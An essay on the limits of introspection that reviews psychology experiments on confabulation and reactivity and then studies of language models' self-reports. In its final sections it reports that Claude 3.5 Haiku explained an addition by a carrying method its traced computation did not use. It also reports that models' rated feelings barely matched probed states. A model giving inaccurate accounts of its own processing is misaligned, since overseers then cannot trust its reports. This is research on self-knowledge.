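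Maier immediately asked people how they had got the idea. "It just dawned on me," one replied, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. Everyone who saw it said that this hint had helped and the moving cord had not. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubted that even the people who correctly named the moving cord were introspecting. The useless hint shows that people can prefer a more plausible cause to the real one, but it doesn't prove that those who named the moving cord were guessing.

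In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "Name a detergent." The pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide."

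Some of them may have been right. If 20% of the students who had learned a pair gave the intended answer, and 10% would have given it anyway, the pair made the difference for only about half of those who gave it. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by estimating how many people each pair had influenced and comparing that with how many said, when asked directly, that it had influenced them. For some answers nobody reported an influence, while for others the number who did was as high as 244% of the estimate. The students were poor at telling which pairs had influenced them.

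In the best-known experiment, passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and when the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), object that position was the wrong thing to ask about, because a test of awareness must be relevant (their name for the information criterion). Shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair unless it seemed worse, they would end up with the last pair, but they would be judging quality when they chose, as they said. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday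 to Thursday and takes the last one has not been unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. Smith and Miller made the same basic argument in 1978.

This is a good defence of the shoppers' honesty, and possibly of their account of their method. But nobody asked them whether they had compared the stockings in this way, so the rule is a conjecture. Even if it is right, the shoppers believed in a difference in quality that did not exist, and wrongly thought the arrangement had not affected their choice. A shopper who knew about the effect could look at the stockings again in a different order.

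Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which would normally make the error rate unrepresentative, but they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter. They discovered the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They also asked students to read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, and removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who read it said it increased the impact.

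### The outside-observer comparison

If people explain themselves using shared theories, someone who knows the situation only from a description should give the same explanations. Bibb Latané and John Darley had already found an example in their experiments on emergencies. The more people witness an emergency, the less likely any one of them is to help. Participants insisted that the presence of others had not influenced them, and people who had only heard about the experiments predicted that it would have no influence.

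Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed to test this more precisely. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five things: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. They then said how each factor had affected each rating.

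To find the actual effect of the coffee accident, for example, the researchers compared the average ratings from women whose files included it with those from women whose files did not. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

| Judgment | Readers' reports against actual effects | Readers' reports against observers' guesses |
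|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' explanations were very similar to the observers' guesses for all four judgments. Both groups were poor at identifying what affected sympathy, flexibility and liking, but extremely good at it for intelligence, where the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. People broadly agree about what makes someone seem intelligent, such as a good academic record, and in this case they were right.

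Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This tests for privileged access, which is knowledge about oneself that an equally informed outsider could not work out. The test is so strict that a woman who had noticed that the academic record impressed her would still fail it, because the observers were nearly perfect and left her no room to do better. The tie at high accuracy is therefore weak evidence either way. The ties at low accuracy are stronger evidence against privileged access, because the readers had plenty of room to beat the observers and did not.

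Each of these correlations compares only five pairs of averages, so one unusual factor could change it a lot. Answers can also match for different reasons, since a reader might remember that the coffee had put her off while an observer might guess that it would. Adair and Spinner argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test of whether participants have access to their own mental processes.

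Beauvois and Cambon (1997) followed up this experiment and found that people's reports matched the real effects when they had been told to memorise the information, but not when they had been forming an impression of the person. They suggest that those who memorised the information then based their judgments on the common theories. If so, their explanations were accurate because the same theories produced both the judgments and the explanations. An observer who shared those theories could have given the same correct explanations.

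### Averages and individuals

The strong agreement between readers and observers is between averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, so that its average effect is zero. Each reader might know her own reaction perfectly, but the averages would not show this.

Smith and Miller obtained Nisbett and Bellows's data and compared each reader's ratings with her own explanations. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) reports that the correlations were small but statistically significant. Readers who said that a factor had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. Smith and Miller considered this clear evidence of access to mental processes. The explanations did contain some information about the individual, but a reader could have got it by looking at her own rating.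 If she had rated the applicant highly, she could infer that the good academic record had helped. The observers could not make this inference because they had no rating to use.

The design also made the question very hard to answer. Each woman read only one version of the file, so she could not compare her reaction to the coffee with how she would have reacted without it. The researchers themselves needed two groups of people to make that comparison. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied that ordinary life is no different, because we meet a warm teacher or a cold one, not two teachers who differ only in warmth. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment's realism, but it also suggests that people may be wrong about causes because they lack a comparison, even if they know exactly what they were thinking.

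Later researchers therefore gave people many cases to judge. MacCoun describes an experiment by Wright and Rip in which 140 high-school students and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges. Everyone then said how much they valued each feature of a college and estimated what their relatives had valued. People described their own preferences more accurately than their relatives did, although the relatives had known them for years and had done the same task. Morris and colleagues similarly found that people choosing homes and films described their own preferences better than observers who had seen all their choices.

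In another study that MacCoun discusses, Weiss and Brown asked women to record their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. The women's views about what affected their mood differed greatly from the statistical estimates of those effects, and a group of observers gave almost the same answers as the women. Having many cases to draw on was evidently not enough to make the women's views accurate. One likely reason for the difference from the college study is that the students and parents had to consider the colleges' features to rank them, while a person can be in a bad mood without thinking about the weather.

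MacCoun's own experiment tested whether attention makes explanations more accurate. People evaluated 32 fictional characters while thinking aloud, while paying careful attention, or without special instructions, and explained their judgments either immediately or a week later. Their explanations were somewhat accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. If people had relied on memories of their thoughts, a week's delay should have made them much less accurate. They may have drawn on lasting preferences instead, although the experiment could have missed a modest difference between conditions.

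### Late and leading questions

Ericsson and Simon's complaint that many of the questions came too late applies only partly to these experiments. Maier questioned people immediately, and Nisbett and Wilson usually did so within seconds or minutes. People can still forget a passing thought within a few minutes, especially if nothing made it seem important. But the stocking shoppers had only just stated their choice, and the stockings were still in front of them.

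Leading questions are a more serious problem. Almost none of the students mentioned the word pairs on their own, but about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect when the experimenter asked about them. The question may have reminded them of a real influence or merely suggested one. Some of the students who read the passage from the novel had never seen the description of the crib and had to say how it would have affected them. Ericsson and Simon objected to hypothetical questions like this. Adair and Spinner argued that people's guesses about what the experimenter wanted to hear could explain much of the evidence.

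Newell and Shanks add that a test of awareness should be reliable, so that factors such as a wish to appear sensible do not affect the answers. A shopper who suspected that position had mattered might have denied it because it sounded foolish. They also want questions to be asked promptly and to meet the sensitivity criterion. In the research they reviewed, they found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agreed that research had not established an intelligent unconscious, but warned against concluding that there are no unconscious influences.

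Nisbett and Wilson conceded some of these points, accepting that people might have denied a cause to avoid looking silly and that another cause might have mattered more. They had not interrupted anyone during a judgment or trained people to observe their own thinking. Their experiments therefore show only that whatever access people have to their own thinking is not enough to accurately answer ordinary questions asked shortly afterwards. This is a weaker claim than that people have no access, but it covers most of the questions people ask each other about their reasons.

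### Explaining a choice one did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme was continuing the work. They had developed a method of getting people to explain a choice they had never made, which could catch an individual giving a false explanation without comparing groups.

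In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked why the person had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

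In 354 such trials, people noticed the swap immediately 13% of the time. Counting those who said later that they had noticed something raises the figure to no more than 26%. People noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Researchers call this failure choice blindness. Supermarket shoppers who tasted two jams or smelled two teas also detected no more than a third of the swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss the changes when researchers take account of attention, engagement and social pressure. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out the possibility that people were simply afraid to mention the swap.

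Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, so these could not have been their real reasons. For example, someone might choose a blonde woman but explain that they preferred dark hair. This is confabulation, a false account of oneself that a person gives without realising that it is invented. Others said they had liked the woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn face, so they were evidently remembering their real choice. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices.

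Explanations of swapped and unswapped choices sound similar, which shows only that a listener can't identify a false explanation from how it sounds. Johansson and colleagues raise the further possibility that ordinary explanations are confabulated too. But a person who likes smiles, chooses a smiling face and gets the same photograph back may give the right reason, even if they find it by looking at the photograph again. The swap also depends on people forgetting which face they chose. Someone who has forgotten is explaining a choice they didn't make, so remembering why they made the real one would hardly help.

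Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students and a very different kind of questioning. After one of the swapped choices, the interviewer gave the student the photograph face down and helped them relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer never asked why, but had the student hear the question again in their mind, picture the two faces, and describe what they had looked at first and how they had known they had decided. After 17 to 45 minutes of this, the student turned the photograph over.

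Students eventually detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) with the interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it. They noticed the swap as soon as they saw the photograph in 32% of cases with the interview and 10% without it. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with expert help.

Their results support the narrower conclusion that the interview helped students remember the face. The students had spent up to 45 minutes recalling a picture, so it is unsurprising that they noticed a different one. They also described how they had chosen, for instance by looking at the whole face and then zooming in on the mouth, but nobody recorded their eye movements to check. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, people could not recognise their own eye movements even in an immediate replay. The interviewers also knew which photographs had been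 swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues say they checked that the interviewers gave no hints about the faces, but subtler encouragement remains possible.

A further study could usefully compare these students with others who spent the same time recalling the faces without describing how they had chosen. For now, the experiment shows that choice blindness depends heavily on what happens between the choice and the explanation. The low detection rates come from people who answered at once, as they would in conversation, and do not mark the limit of what people can remember about their choices.

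### Split-brain patients

The cause of a person's behaviour is most clearly separate from their explanation of it when their brain hemispheres can't communicate normally. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the field of view and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere also controls speech. In these patients, an experimenter can therefore show something to one hemisphere alone.

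In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once. His left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. From a set of pictures in front of him, he then chose related ones, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When the experimenters asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

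The first half of this answer was right, but the second half was a confabulation. P.S. had chosen the shovel with his left hand because it went with the snow, which his speaking hemisphere had not seen. That hemisphere could see what he had chosen, so he made up a reason that fitted. In a similar test, the experimenters showed the instruction "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood up and, when they asked where he was going, said he wanted to get a drink.

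Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constantly explains what a person does, in healthy people as well as patients. The split-brain cases show that someone can explain their behavior fluently without any information about its real cause, and without seeming to notice that the information is missing. We can't infer from them how often healthy people do this, because surgery had cut the route that carries this information to the speaking hemisphere in a healthy brain. There were also few patients, and epilepsy had affected their brains for years before the operation. Researchers therefore still have to test healthy people in a particular situation to find out whether they confabulate in it.

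### Thoughts and their causes

Even allowing for these objections, there is good evidence that people often misidentify the causes of their judgments. They can make this mistake shortly after the judgment, with the relevant object in front of them, and when the experimenter asks directly about the real cause. The experiments give much less reason to doubt what people say they are thinking at the moment. Maier's professor may well have pictured monkeys swinging from trees. If he made a mistake, it was to treat that picture as the source of his idea and overlook the moving cord.

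Nisbett and Wilson similarly distinguished between content and process. They accepted that people have access to content, such as what they are attending to, what they currently feel and what they plan to do. Smith and Miller objected that the distinction was circular, because one could call anything that people report accurately "content" and anything they get wrong "process". A more useful distinction is between what someone thought and what made them think it. People can report a thought by remembering it. To know what caused it, they also need to know whether they would have had the thought without the supposed cause, and they can't remember that because it didn't happen.

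Reports of past thoughts are less reliable than reports of current ones. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high-school students gave their opinions on several issues, including busing, the policy of transporting children between districts to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, they discussed busing in small groups, each with a student the researchers had prepared to argue persuasively against the others. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, reminding them that their answers could be checked. On average, those who had supported busing remembered having opposed it. They could presumably report their new opinions, but they mistook them for their old ones.

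People often do not realise how little they know about the causes of their own judgments. The psychologist Emily Pronin coined the term "introspection illusion" for the tendency to trust one's own introspections more than other people's. When people consider whether they are biased, they search their thoughts, find no intention to be unfair, and conclude that they are not biased. They judge other people mainly by what they do. Even when researchers give them detailed reports of what others were thinking, they trust those reports less than their own introspections. Some of this caution is reasonable, because another person might be lying. But failing to find a biased thought is poor evidence that one's judgment is unbiased. The stocking shoppers might also have found no thought about position, even though position affected their choices.

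People can make the same mistake even after hearing the correct explanation. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, participants took a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling, which are also common reactions to electric shocks. They then accepted four times as much current as people who had no pill to blame for these symptoms. Only three of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. One participant, whose answer was typical, said they had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the experimenter explained the theory, participants typically said that many people probably did react that way, but that they themselves had not. Some may have been right about themselves, but the difference between the groups was too large for all of them to have been exceptions.

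## What describing a skill does to it

A person's description of a skill can also be wrong because asking for it changes the process being described. Psychologists call this reactivity. It is a different problem from ignorance or confabulation, and more thorough questioning may make it worse, because giving more detail requires the person to do more things they would not normally do while using the skill.

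The effect depends partly on when people describe the skill. Golfers who describe a putt while making it may alter it. If they describe it afterwards, they may alter their memory of it and the way they putt next. A researcher who checks the description against the next putt may then be checking it against something the description helped produce.

### Describing a face

Most people recognise faces easily without being able to say how. In 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some people then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated task, such as listing American states and their capitals. When they all tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight photographs, those who had described him did much worse. Putting a perceptual experience into words can make later recognition or judgment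 worse, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

Later studies generally found a smaller effect. They also reported statistically significant results more often than expected from such small samples, which suggests that some failures went unpublished. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore had 31 laboratories repeat the experiment with the original video and line-up. Because of a mistake in the instructions, participants described the robber straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes, instead of doing the crossword first. This order resembled another of the 1990 experiments, so the researchers kept the results. Then 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment in the intended order.

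| Order of events | Laboratories | Drop in correct choices, 1990 | Drop in correct choices, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, delay, line-up | 31 | 22 points | 4.0 points (95% interval 0.9 to 7.2) |
| Video, delay, description, line-up | 22 | 25 points | 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5) |

All 22 laboratories that used the intended order found that describing the robber made people worse at identifying him. With the other order, no single laboratory's result ruled out zero effect, and Alogna and colleagues found the effect only by combining the results. Schooler (2014) wrote that any outcome would support an effect he had endorsed, because he had argued both that verbal overshadowing was real and that it had shrunk over the years. The original samples were small, so it is hard to tell whether it has shrunk.

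It is also unclear why the order matters, because reversing it changed both how long people waited to describe the robber and how soon the line-up followed the description. Describing the robber may do harm only if the line-up follows immediately. Police would then have less reason to worry, since witnesses rarely describe a suspect just before a line-up. But the harm may instead come from describing a face some time after seeing it, as most witnesses do.

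### Why describing a face might hurt

One explanation is that people later remember what they wrote instead of what they saw. If so, describing something should most harm people who perceive more than they can put into words. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) discusses an experiment in which people tasted a wine and later tried to identify it among others. Describing the wine made regular wine drinkers without training worse at this. It did not harm trained experts, who had the vocabulary, or people who did not drink wine, who presumably noticed less to begin with. In a similar experiment with mushrooms, researchers gave people different kinds of training, and describing a mushroom did harm only after training in how mushrooms look.

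This explanation can't account for all the evidence. In one experiment, people saw 13 faces and described only the last, yet they became worse at recognising the other 12 as well. Many studies have also found that people who write better descriptions are no better at recognising the face.

These results fit better with the idea that describing a face makes people focus on separate features, such as the nose, when recognition depends on how the whole face looks. Researchers have produced a similar effect without asking for a description, by showing people large letters made up of small ones. Naming the small letters made people worse at identifying the robber, while naming the large letters made them better. *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002) adds that non-verbal tasks after the description can undo the harm, as listening to music or working on a maze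 did in one study. A delay might also give people time to return to their usual way of looking at faces, although doing a crossword during the delay would probably keep them thinking in words. Chin and Schooler acknowledge that surprisingly few studies had tried to measure the shift directly.

Describing a face might also make people more cautious about choosing anyone. In a 2004 study, people who had described the robber did better when he was missing from the line-up, because they were more willing to say he wasn't there. When everyone had to choose somebody, describing made no difference. However, other researchers have found verbal overshadowing even when people had to choose. In the 2014 replication, among people who failed to identify the robber, those who had described him were less likely to have picked an innocent person. This fits with greater caution, but the robber was in every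 line-up, so the replication can't show whether describing him also damaged people's memory.

Chin and Schooler expect different explanations to apply in different situations, and in *When Do Words Hurt?*, Brown, Brandimonte and colleagues also argue for several processes. More recently, *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia* reported the effect in 70 people with ordinary mental imagery but not in 61 people who cannot form mental images. This result fits more than one explanation. People who cannot form mental images may have no remembered image for the words to interfere with, or describing a face may not change how they process it.

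The explanations have different consequences for self-report. If describing a face only makes people cautious, their memory of it is intact. But if the description replaces the memory, it can lead them to make choices that wrongly seem to confirm it. Suppose a witness wrongly writes that the robber had thin lips and then, relying on that description, picks a thin-lipped man from the line-up. The description would seem accurate because it matches the choice, even though it doesn't match the face the witness saw.

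### Describing a movement

In 2008, Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson tested whether describing a putt disrupts it (summarised in *Novice motor performance*, Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues, 2012). Eighty golfers practised a 183-centimetre putt until they had holed three in a row. They then spent five minutes either describing what they remembered of putting or working on an unrelated verbal task, and tried to hole three in a row again. Among the 40 better golfers, who averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes, those who had described their putting needed twice as many putts as those who had done the verbal task. Describing it had no significant effect on the other 40, who averaged 54.6 strokes.

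The University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills* presents this as one reason why people who teach a skill often can't perform it as well as they would like. The experiment supports that only indirectly, because it involved no teaching and even the better golfers were amateurs. Flegal and Anderson suggested that recalling facts about a movement may temporarily interfere with the procedural knowledge that guides it. Better golfers rely more on this knowledge, so the interference would affect them more. Alternatively, golfers who have just described the parts of a putt may keep paying attention to those parts as they putt.

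Chauvel and colleagues tested the idea on 80 people who had never played golf. Half started 25 centimetres from the hole and moved back, so they made few errors and had little reason to work out rules. The other half started at 225 centimetres and moved closer, so they missed often and tried more strategies. After 160 putts, half of each group spent three minutes writing down what they had focused on, while the others did word puzzles. Everyone then took 40 putts from 125 centimetres.

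Writing a description did not significantly affect the people who had made few errors, although they should have been harmed most if describing interferes with procedural knowledge. Among those who had missed often, people who did the puzzles improved from 24.8 successful putts out of 40 to 30.5, while people who wrote a description improved only from 26.3 to 28.8. Chauvel and colleagues suggest that writing had distorted the rules these people were relying on. The evidence is not strong, because the difference between the two groups was no longer significant (p = .08) when the researchers compared each person's final score with the one their earlier putts predicted. Still, there was no sign in the experiment that describing the skill helped anyone.

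The idea of training people with few or many rules comes from Richard Masters, who argued in 1992 that explicit rules make a skill more likely to break down under pressure. In his experiment, novices who had learned to putt from explicit instructions coped less well with stress than novices who had picked up few rules. A common interpretation is that anxious people use the rules to try to control movements that would go better without such control.

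Lee, Acuña and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Limiting motor skill knowledge via incidental training protects against choking under pressure*, but they prefer another explanation. When offered large cash rewards for performing a movement skill, people who had trained with cues that let them plan each movement got worse, but people whose training had left them with little explicit knowledge did not. Lee and colleagues think the money mainly distracted people from the task. Either way, training that leaves people with less to report may make a skill more robust under pressure.

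People can think about a movement without spoiling it. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* reports that more-skilled golfers voiced more thoughts while putting than less-skilled golfers. Toner and Moran's *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics* reports that expert golfers holed as many putts as usual while deliberately adjusting their technique, but the timing of their strokes changed. An unchanged outcome therefore does not show that the process is unchanged, and a description of the process could be wrong even if the person performs as well as before.

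Describing a movement can even help people learn it. Kawasaki, Kono and Tozawa (2019), in *Efficacy of Verbally Describing One's Own Body Movement in Motor Skill Acquisition*, had 36 young adults practise rotating two wooden balls in their left hand for five minutes. Half then spent two minutes explaining aloud how to do it and giving tips, while the other half read a scientific magazine aloud. By the next day, those who had explained the skill had improved from 11.5 rotations a minute to 21.0, while those who had read aloud had improved from 12.7 to 14.7. The group that explained the skill also dropped the balls less often.

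The wording of the request may help explain why these learners benefited when Chauvel and colleagues' novices did not. Someone asked for tips looks for something that works, which could be useful even if it is not how they have been rotating the balls. A person recalling what they attended to over 160 putts has less reason to look for improvements. However, the tasks also differed, and each group had only 18 people. Kawasaki and colleagues did not check whether the descriptions were accurate, and as with Polanyi's swimmers, better performance is not evidence that they were.

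### Giving reasons and thinking aloud

Giving reasons can change a judgment as well as a movement. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, which Chin and Schooler describe, people tasted and rated several strawberry jams. Before rating them, some people had to list and analyse why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings agreed less with those of a consumer magazine's expert tasters than did the ratings of people who had simply tasted the jams.

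Analysing reasons changed these judgments, but it is debatable whether it made them worse, since people are entitled to like a jam that experts dislike. Someone who analyses their reasons before rating a jam may give reasons that fit the rating perfectly, because the reasons helped to produce it. They may still be wrong about what they would have liked without the analysis. To find that out, a researcher needs ratings from people who were never asked for reasons.

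The risk seems much smaller when people only say what they are already thinking. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, but asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved their performance. Ericsson and Simon had predicted that explaining would change the thought process and thinking aloud would not.

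Even when explaining a task improves performance, it is a problem for anyone who wants to know how people usually do the task. Someone who solves a puzzle only because they had to explain each step is describing a method they would not have used in silence. The meta-analysis does not contradict the experiments on faces and putting, where people gave their descriptions afterwards and researchers measured what they did next. Whether describing helps or harms performance also seems to depend on the task. Working through a problem step by step often helps, but it may be a poor way to recognise a face.

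Thinking aloud can also change performance on some tasks even when its average effect across tasks is near zero. In *Skimming the surface* (Lane and Schooler, 2004), people read a story and had to recall an earlier one that was like it. Those who thought aloud were less likely to recall a story with the same underlying structure and more likely to recall one that was only superficially similar. An earlier study found that thinking aloud made people worse at problems that require sudden insight, though not at problems they could reason through. But *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) reports that thinking aloud did not disrupt performance among 201 people answering trick questions, which tempt the reader into a quick wrong answer.

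Thinking aloud is therefore a good way to learn what people think during tasks that they already do partly in words. But even when it does not disturb the task, the record can be incomplete. A ball catcher could say every conscious thought aloud and still make every catch, but never mention the angle of gaze.

### When a model writes out its reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so asking it to show its reasoning when it would otherwise have answered directly changes the computation it performs. This often improves its answers, which is why developers now train models to reason at length.

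Written reasoning can also make models worse at a task. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested models on versions of six tasks where psychologists had found that deliberating or thinking in words can hurt people's performance. Written reasoning clearly hurt the models on three: recognising faces, learning an artificial grammar from examples, and learning to classify items when the rule has exceptions. Results on the other three were mixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that models don't share some of the limits that make deliberation hard for people, such as a small working memory.

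The largest gap, 36.3 percentage points on the grammar task, was between OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasoned before answering, and GPT-4o, which answered directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but accuracy also fell when the same model reasoned first instead of answering directly. Developers have since replaced these models with far more capable ones, which may do much better. The finding is useful mainly as an example of how asking for reasoning can change what a model does. Even if a chain of thought accurately describes the run in which the model wrote it, it does not describe what the model does when it answers directly.

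### Asking a model how it feels

Asking about an internal state can also change it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model, which played the user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its happiness from 0 to 9. They also asked separately how interested, focused and impulsive it was.

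To get a ground truth, Martorell and Bianchi built a probe to read each state from the model's activations. For happiness, they had the model answer neutral questions, sometimes with an instruction to be happy and sometimes with one to be sad. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave them a direction, and they could score any later activations by how far they lay along it. The probes passed two checks. Pushing the model's activations along each direction changed its writing in the expected way, and telling the model to express a state usually raised that state's score.

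The ratings were only weakly related to the scores from the response just before the question. When a probe score rose by one standard deviation, the matching rating rose by 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations on average, depending on the state. The relationship was stronger, 0.09 to 0.33, when the researchers took the score after the question, just before the model answered. Over the ten turns, the average ratings for happiness, interest and focus went up while the probe scores went down.

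The later measurement differs from the earlier one not only in following the rating question but also in coming from a single token instead of a whole response. Martorell and Bianchi therefore continued the same conversation in two ways, once with the rating question and once with the user's real next message, and took the probe score at the start of the model's reply each time. The rating was almost unrelated to the score after the real message. The two scores typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations, so the question had greatly changed the state that the probes measured.

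A question about the length of the model's previous response, which didn't mention feelings, changed the scores just as much. The change may therefore have come mostly from interrupting the conversation to ask for a number. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may also pick up the emotional tone of the text rather than any state of the model's own. The experiment shows that asking a model how it feels changes its activations, but not that it makes the model happier or sadder.

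The ratings did draw on these activations to some extent. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction while asking about the matching state, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 cases. But the ratings were not specific. Only nine of the 32 were more closely related to the probe for their own state than to any of the other three, and the models gave fairly similar ratings when asked about the user's state. Larger models' ratings did not match the state before the question any better, although the largest model in the study was small by current standards. The models also had to answer with a single digit, and might do better if they could reason first.

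These results show how easily a researcher could overestimate a model's self-knowledge. Asking for a rating may put the model into a new state, which the rating then reflects, or the probe may be detecting the number that the model is about to give. Someone who measured the activations only after asking would find a moderate relationship with the rating and might conclude that the model had reported a state it was already in. The line-up has the same problem, because the thin-lipped man matches a description that influenced the choice.

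### Running the same conversation with and without the question

Researchers can measure reactivity much more directly in models than in people. Once a golfer has spent five minutes describing a putt, nobody can find out how that golfer would have putted otherwise. Researchers have to compare different people, whose performance varies for many other reasons, or the same person on different occasions, when practice and fatigue also affect the result. This is why it took 31 laboratories to detect a drop of four percentage points in the experiment with the robber.

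A researcher can save a conversation with a model and continue it from the same point with and without the question. The weights and earlier activations are identical, so any difference comes from what the researcher adds or from randomness in how the program picks each word. Martorell and Bianchi avoided that randomness by calculating the average rating from the probabilities the model gave to each digit. They also left the question and answer out of the continuing conversation, so that asking at one turn could not affect the next.

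In a standard model, a question can't overwrite the activations that came before it, so the model could report its earlier state accurately even while the question was producing a new one. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that their models did this, but researchers can still check a model's report against the earlier activations. Describing a face may damage a person's memory of it, and researchers have no copy of the original memory to compare with the description.

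Researchers making this comparison must still choose what to put in place of the question. A model computes nothing while it waits, so it has no equivalent of a person being left alone with their thoughts. Martorell and Bianchi used the user's real next message. That message has its own effects, so the figure of 3.1 standard deviations measures the distance between two replies, not between a question and silence. Using several different messages would show how much of that distance is due to the question.

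## Checking a model's explanation against its mechanism or a planted cause

A model's saved activations are useful only if researchers can work out what those activations were doing. Researchers can do this, at least in part, for a few simple tasks, and then compare the model's explanation with the computation itself. For other tasks, they can plant a cause in the prompt and see whether the model mentions it, or test whether another model could have given the same explanation.

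### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 without writing out any working. They found two main parallel routes through the network.

One route estimated the size of the sum. Some parts of the network responded to a number near 36 together with a number near 60, and they activated others that represent a sum near 92. The second route found the last digit. It detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and used what amounts to a memorised table to get a last digit of 5. The network then combined the two results to get the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The estimate can be rough, since anything between 90 and 100 would also have led to 95.

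The researchers then asked Haiku for the sum in an ordinary question and had it briefly explain its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They checked that Haiku had used the same two routes on this version of the question.

The explanation is partly right. Haiku did combine the 6 and the 9, and it used a memorised fact about one-digit numbers, as most people do. But the explanation left out the estimate, and neither route has a step that corresponds to carrying a 1.

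### How complete the tracing is

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they usually have many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate much of Haiku's computation using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many fit a simple description, such as "ends in 6". For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer. They kept the strongest connections and grouped similar features by hand.

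The resulting diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had looked up 9 + 9 for the last digit and kept the estimate. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

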